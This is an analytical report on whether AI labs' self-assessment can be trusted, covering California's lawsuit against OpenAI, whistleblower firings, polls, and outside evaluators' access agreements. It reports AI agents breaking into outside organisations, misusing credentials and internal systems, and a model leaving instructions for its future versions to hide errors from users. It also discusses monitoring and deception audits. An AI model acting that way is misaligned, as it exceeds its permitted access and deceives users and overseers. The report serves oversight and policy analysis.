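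According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published report differs slightly, saying that the company received its own alert the day before it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. In both accounts, OpenAI failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

California says OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, KPBS reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred that distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in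 CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

On July 28 OpenAI had written that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials on public services. That does not necessarily conflict with the figure of 80, because OpenAI's review was still going on in July and a loss of control could include an agent that broke a rule without leaving the company's network. But nobody outside the company and the attorney general's office can tell how many of the 80 were minor.

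According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. Prompt notice can matter even more in a case like this than it did for Hugging Face, which had found the intruders and shut them out before OpenAI called. If a government has not noticed an intrusion, it cannot find out what the intruder saw or warn the people affected until the company tells it.

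California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking about safety. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A company facing a lawsuit has legal reasons to be careful about what it answers, so a failure to answer is poor evidence of what it knows.

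OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, citing its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. His first point is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

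California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named companies, the maximum penalties would total $400,000, about what the outside researchers used in computing credits. A different count could produce a much larger sum. Even so, the orders to change practices and give up profits would probably affect OpenAI's incentives more than the penalties would.

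### Faults that developers found and reported themselves

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations months earlier. It announced the finding on July 30. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the earliest of the tests took place in April and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems.

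*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one break-in, and nobody detected any of the break-ins when they happened.

This is evidence both for and against self-assessment. Anthropic's checks failed for up to three months, and the company reviewed its records only after learning from a competitor's failure what to look for. But it then found the break-ins and made them public, though it could probably have kept quiet for some time. No outside evaluator had found them. The mistake also occurred in a contractor's set-up, so bringing in an outside organisation had created a risk as well as a check.

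Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the failures at both companies only because the companies chose to disclose them. That describes the Anthropic case well but is less true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems in their evidence, so they might well have identified OpenAI without its help. OpenAI could still have hidden the warnings from May, June and early July, which nobody outside the company had seen.

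OpenAI published those warnings in its own report even though they are among the most damaging facts in it, and the state repeats the allegation of missed signs in its lawsuit. OpenAI knew that outside researchers had read some of its records, so it may have expected some of the facts to come out anyway. If other developers conclude from this that candour mainly gives evidence to the people suing them, they may write less informative reports. Required reporting would weaken that incentive, because secretive companies would have to disclose such facts too.

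### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The cases show that self-assessment can miss serious faults, even when a company has skilled staff and working alarms, but they cannot show how often this happens. Published cases leave out most faults that developers found and repaired before release, and all faults that both developers and outsiders missed. News organisations are also more likely to report the alarming cases.

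Estimating how much a developer misses requires information that developers seldom publish. Suppose a company has a private list of 60 faults in a model. Outside testers who have not seen the list find 20 faults, 15 of which are already on it. The company had therefore caught 75% of the faults that the outsiders found. If it caught the same share of all the model's faults, the total would be 80, and the company would have missed about 20, including 15 that nobody has found yet.

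Readers need both numbers, because the company's checks would look hopeless if the outsiders published only the five faults that were new to it, and perfect if the company published only the 15 it already knew about. The company also needs to finalize its list before it sees the outsiders' results. Even then, the estimate of how many faults remain hidden would probably be too low, because some faults are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. The more the two teams rely on the same methods, the more hidden faults the estimate will miss.

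Outsiders also make mistakes, and these can look like failures by the company. Until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought one agent's name referred to a phase of the agents' project. They caught the error because OpenAI let them return and gave them more data. An outside tester who gets a few days with a model and cannot discuss the results with its developer might publish a similar mistake, or wrongly report that the model is safe.

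The incidents California describes would be a better starting point for an estimate than the few reported in the news, because OpenAI compiled the count itself and it includes cases that outsiders had not found. For each incident, OpenAI could publish what the agent did, how serious it was, whether the company or someone else noticed it first, and how many days that took.

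## What employees report and whom the public trusts

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter twenty House Democrats sent Sam Altman on October 29, 2026. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, and that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

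If accurate, the account is more direct evidence that launch dates weakened OpenAI's oversight than anything in the company's own report on the attack. But the main model in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the account comes third-hand, from unnamed employees through a newspaper and then a political letter. Much testimony from inside AI companies is also highly relevant but hard to check.

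### What OpenAI staff said in 2024

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left the company, although OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them for allegedly leaking information. Other people who knew Leike's team supported his complaint about computing power, but outsiders cannot easily test his judgement about OpenAI's culture.

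Daniel Kokotajlo had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly once AI reached human-level general ability. OpenAI wanted him to sign a promise never to disparage the company. He refused, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

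His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he believed what he said, though he could still have been wrong. The agreement also makes the silence of other former employees hard to interpret. Some may have had nothing to complain about, and others may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns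 internally and publicly without retaliation.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the whistleblowers for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. They could reasonably answer that confidentiality was the problem they were writing about, but readers still could not check the accusation without more detail.

That summer, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Five senators then asked Altman about agreements that might discourage employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

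### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many more employees spoke publicly in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to pace AI development. They wanted an international effort to slow the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, later put the number of signatories at 1,386. That October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their own open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

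In a post quoted by thezvi, Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, which implies a total workforce of 14,000 to 17,000. Those who did not sign did not necessarily disagree, since some may never have seen the letter or may have worried about their jobs. But signatures do not measure average opinion either. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman, and many of them presumably thought he was running the company well.

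The 2026 letter is good evidence that concern about speed extends beyond a few departing employees. It is weaker evidence about testing, because someone can think the industry is moving too fast and still consider their own company's evaluations honest. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. His warning is also weaker evidence about testing, because it is a forecast about AI rather than a report of a skipped or falsified test.

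### Why OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had been prominent in debates about safety. Wang had coined the term "pacing". Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Korbak and Balesni had long argued that models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, should stay readable so that people can use it to catch a model misbehaving. Over the summer Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. He says he sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt,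 then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

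| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | A breach of trust in how he had communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
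| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It told NPR that each case involved more than one violation and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access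 to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

The researchers deny being The Information's source or ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Deleting messages also destroys evidence, so those that could have cleared the researchers, or shown that OpenAI was right, may no longer exist.

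Nobody has shown publicly who leaked the information about Astra, what the three allegedly mishandled, or whether OpenAI would have fired less outspoken staff for the same conduct. The timing gives critics reason to be suspicious. But OpenAI employed hundreds of people who had signed the pacing letter, so dissent alone does not explain why it fired these three. The researchers may also have broken an unclear rule in good faith. Balesni, who believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, said part of him hoped the cause was merely "a badly executed investigation" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

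OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said the company had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo on its poor security. thezvi cautioned at the time, in *OpenAI #8*, that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. Two similar disputes make a pattern more plausible, but they don't establish what happened in either.

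### What the researchers asked for

On October 8 the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They asked the company to keep its September promise to bring outside safety auditors into the organisation, and not to use the firings as a reason to withdraw it. They also asked it to keep its most advanced models monitorable and to let its safety researchers continue talking openly with outside researchers. They wanted written rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations to make such conversations possible.

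A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. Publishing clear rules would be better evidence that it agrees, because employees and outsiders could then see what the company allows.

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent eleven sets of questions, due by November 13, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. Answers would do more to settle the dispute than further statements that OpenAI values debate.

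### Why outside evaluators depend on employees

The case could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. Evaluators from METR and Redwood had to request data after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators in that position need to know what records exist, and often only an employee can tell them.

Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to a visiting evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. If only three employees know, the same fear cuts the evaluator's chance from 49% to 14%. The evaluator would see no sign that anything had changed, and might report in good faith that the staff had raised no concerns.

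Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a count of how many employees feel that way. But his claim is plausible, because employees who don't know exactly why a colleague lost their job can't be sure how to avoid losing theirs.

OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff share. Its model designs could help competitors, and the company would have good reason to keep evaluators out if each employee decided alone which secrets to tell them. Clear rules would protect both sides. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design, or architecture, of its models, so staff don't have to guess what they can share. But that exception covers the same kind of information that worried Korbak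 and Balesni, because a change of architecture could make a model's reasoning impossible to read.

### How much weight insiders' accounts deserve

Employees know things that outsiders can't learn from a system card, such as which tests the company dropped and who objected. But those who speak publicly are not a random sample, because contented staff seldom write open letters. People who leave after losing an argument may remember their employer's motives as worse than they were. Employees who own shares may be biased in the company's favor, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

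Confidentiality limits what both the companies and their critics can say. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is a normal policy and can protect the people it has dismissed, but it also lets the company refer to a serious breach without describing it. Either side's general statements about the other's motives therefore deserve little weight.

Specific claims deserve more weight, especially when several people make them independently or documents could disprove them. For example, an email or a meeting record could show whether the claim "Executives rejected our request for more monitoring" is true. A confidential survey of everyone who works on testing would be better still, because it would include the people who never speak up. Investigators learned more about how common undue pressure was from Boeing's 2016 survey of its certification staff than they could have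 from a few resignations.

### What protection whistleblowers have

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. The main federal statute protects government workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but not employees of private companies. Other federal laws protect private-sector staff who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. According to Sayidali and colleagues, these laws generally do not cover warnings about AI safety, and most states protect only people who report a breach of the law.

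California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects some safety warnings. But Sayidali and colleagues say the warning must concern a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A warning that a company's agents might break into someone else's servers could easily fall short of that. The standard suits the worst dangers, but employees are more likely to see the smaller failures that come first.

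Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

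Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further than these bills. They are not neutral, since Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, as he explains in a Fortune article about the firings. But they identify a problem that the bill would not remove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. A law against retaliation would give someone in her position grounds to sue, but a court would still have to work out the employer's real reason, as it would for Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

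### What the public says in polls

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to keep AI safe without outside rules. An online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on September 20, 2026, found that many lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

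Quinnipiac University asked about company leaders and independent standards in a poll. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) covered it on October 1, and Elbalad News' *استطلاع*, an Arabic-language report, gives more detail. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, published another poll a week later, which Ortutay and Sanders describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

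| Poll of Americans, 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, reported October 1 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or none |
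| Quinnipiac, reported October 1 | Making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% in favour |
| AP-NORC, published October 8 | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, published October 8 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 86% support for independent standards is impressive because the question mentioned a drawback. But supporting an independent standard doesn't necessarily mean supporting an independent tester, since a company could test its own model against a standard someone else wrote. Since only 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 12% of respondents wanted independent standards without expressing that distrust. They may see these standards the way many people see restaurant inspections, which diners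 can support while trusting the restaurant where they eat.

People can want the government involved without trusting those who run it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

### Fear of AI and distrust of companies

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in company leaders. These were not necessarily the same people, since the share who held both views could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. Someone can fear AI and still think that Anthropic tests it honestly, while someone else may distrust the companies because they dismiss talk of extinction as advertising.

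Some of the distrust probably has little to do with AI. In a Newsweek discussion after the November midterm elections, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked public frustration to longstanding distrust of big technology companies, particularly social media platforms. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry less about any specific thing AI had done than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. Mills (2026) reports both comments in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

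Poll results seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 elections. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in post-election polling, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

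These results are compatible if the lower figure comes from a question about the main reason for a vote, because a voter can care a lot about AI and still care more about prices. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

However, the exit polls are poor evidence of what voters think about safety testing. Voters can oppose a nearby data centre because of its effects on the environment and local resources without having a view on whether OpenAI ran its evaluations properly. They might also support a crackdown because they worry about jobs.

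Opinion can also follow the news, though the Reuters/Ipsos series is weak evidence of this. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a month of resignations and warnings. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

These polls can't show whether the distrust is deserved. Few respondents will have read a system card, and people might distrust a developer just as much if it tested perfectly but published nothing. Polls measure how much confidence people have, but the trust gap depends on how much confidence outsiders could justify from the evidence. The public could have too little confidence in a careful company, or too much in a careless one whose failures few people knew about.

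Distrust can still affect companies, whether or not they deserve it. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that the party and its allies plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

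## How far outside evaluators and laws replace the developer's word

An outside evaluator can find a fault in a model, but usually only the developer can fix it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers fix the faults these evaluators find.

### What developers did about evaluators' findings

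The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They narrowed these to 211 that reported bad results for an identifiable model or developer and might point to a serious hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

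The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company described a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. The researchers could document an effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

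The 86% figure does not mean that companies ignored 154 dangers. A company may have fixed a fault without saying who found it, or before the evaluator's report came out. It may have withdrawn the model, decided that the finding was wrong, or kept a fix secret for security reasons. Several findings can also concern the same weakness, so there may be fewer than 154 faults.

The public record is consistent with companies having acted on anywhere from 14% to 100% of the 179 findings. If they quietly fixed half of the 154 findings that have no publicly documented remedy, they acted on 102 in total, or 57%. If they fixed nine in ten of the 154, they acted on about 91%. The share of faults they cured could even be below 14%, because documented remedies do not always work.

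That range is so wide that outsiders learn very little about how companies behave. It does show that publishing a finding is not enough for the public to see what happened next. A written reply from the company would help, and it need not reveal how a safeguard works. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days and explain any rejection. Casper and colleagues want similar formal steps for AI, including follow-up checks on whether the remedy worked.

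AI companies have occasionally done something similar. METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to look for dangerous abilities in gpt-oss, a model the public can download. In October 2025, METR published details of its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up.

### From informal tests to desks in the office

Outside evaluators had much less access when they started. METR, then part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The testers could not use the final version of the model or train it further, and they wrote that a reliable judgement would require both. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, that its early work for the companies was informal, and that it did not yet have formal arrangements for access.

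For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report, but it relied partly on checklist answers from Anthropic that it could not publish. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of the company's claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to bring evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that during negotiations both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic announced its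 agreement with METR on October 15. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, the day California sued it.

### What METR and Apollo can see and publish

Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo are the easiest to compare, because Anthropic and Apollo have both described their terms in some detail. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026) quotes Anthropic's post. The Apollo terms come from its own announcement, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes it, and from the summary in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

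| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team and time | Six people, in place by October 15, 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training records and unfinished versions of models, within agreed claims, models and periods |
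| Staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in those closed categories | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
| Money and resources | METR accepts no payment for evaluations | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power for the tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance; METR can say publicly whether it was justified | OpenAI can ask for it to protect confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
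| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions, methods and limitations |

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI had already reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in OpenAI's own work, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

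These are serious claims, but Apollo can examine them only for the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. Suppose a developer makes 30 safety claims and three of them are wrong. An evaluator who checks three claims at random, and always recognises a wrong one, has a 28% chance of finding at least one error. If the evaluator makes a new random selection of three each quarter for a year, and nobody corrects the errors in the meantime, the chance rises to 73%. If the developer picks the claims, the chance could be zero however long the evaluator stays.

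METR gains a good deal from being able to look around inside Anthropic. Six people cannot repeat all the work of Anthropic's much larger safety staff, but they can choose what to check, and the staff cannot be sure in advance what that will be.

### Whether OpenAI can veto Apollo's findings

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has "final say on much of what is being investigated". The objection is fair, since OpenAI can limit the scope of the work and the choice of staff. But under Apollo's published terms, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

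OpenAI has more control over information from its employees. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a manager had cancelled a test, for example, Apollo would have to find a record of the cancellation or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not report what the employee had said.

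There is a reasonable case for the rule, because employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct them. But much of what employees can add to the documents was never written down. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm something will not know whether Apollo had heard about a cancelled test or a trivial complaint.

METR has a stronger formal position at Anthropic, but even narrow categories of redaction can cover a great deal, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. Evidence of how quickly a company is improving its models will nearly always be commercially sensitive. METR could at least tell readers how much was missing.

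Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators, and so far only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those at the lowest need it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. That subject includes the judgement on whether a model has reached CB-2, one of the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

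### What OpenAI's other three assessors will do

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. In that proposal, METR said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The two organisations also plan to assess whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch bad behaviour, but they had not settled the scope of that assessment when OpenAI announced it.

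Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough. It also plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This may be the most useful of the four assessments, because outsiders have rarely been able to see how OpenAI uses test results in that decision. However, Mother Jones notes that Transluce will have access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

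Goodfire's work is more like consulting. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of the results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that access to internal resources should help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Goodfire may well find such failures, but an organisation whose main job is to help a company improve its models is in a poor position to tell the public whether the company can be trusted.

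### What critics wanted from OpenAI

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say the November agreements fall well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

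Access to Slack matters because evaluators usually learn only what they think to ask about. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop even though agents were misusing an internal system. An evaluator who could read such discussions might notice a poor decision that nobody had reported. The messages would also contain trade secrets and private conversations, so a company could reasonably limit which channels an evaluator reads or how the evaluator uses the messages. OpenAI has not given its assessors even limited access.

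Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can compare the promise with the terms. Mowshowitz, who has no such dispute, reached much the same conclusion. He also praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and noted that it had invited them voluntarily.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

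The lack of standards explains why two companies might write different contracts. It explains less well why OpenAI gave Apollo less freedom than Anthropic had given METR a month earlier, since by then OpenAI had an example to copy. OpenAI's programme does have an advantage, though. It uses four organisations, so one is more likely to catch what another misses, whereas METR is the only evaluator with full access at Anthropic.

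### Four levels of assurance

Readers told that outsiders "assessed" a model need to know how much those outsiders took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly for this reason. An auditor at the lower levels relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions about a particular system, while one at the higher levels takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

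Suppose a developer claims that its agents have never switched off their monitoring. The examples below show roughly what an auditor could rule out at each level.

| Level | What distinguishes it | What the auditor could rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, as of January 2026 | That the model readily switches off monitoring in the auditor's own tests |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | That the company overlooked such cases in records the auditor could examine |
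| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still; not yet feasible | That the records left out important systems by mistake |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to exclude significant deception; not yet feasible | That the company falsified the records or hid some of them |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears to be moving towards AAL-2, because the evaluators can look at internal tools and talk to staff across the company. Apollo's arrangement is narrower but still goes well beyond testing a finished model. Neither arrangement lets evaluators rule out deception by a determined company.

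An AAL-2 assessment could still catch much of what matters when a company makes honest mistakes, including a verdict that relies on weak evidence. It would have been enough to examine OpenAI's response to the alerts in June, since the company had records of them. The higher levels matter more if a company might lie to keep developing a model, or if the model itself might have altered the records.

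An assurance level also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to expire automatically when an assumption stops being true. If METR had studied a company's largest training run, for example, its conclusions would not automatically apply to the next run. The researchers recommend continuous automated checks for things that change quickly and less frequent reviews for things that change slowly, such as safety culture.

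### Who pays the evaluators

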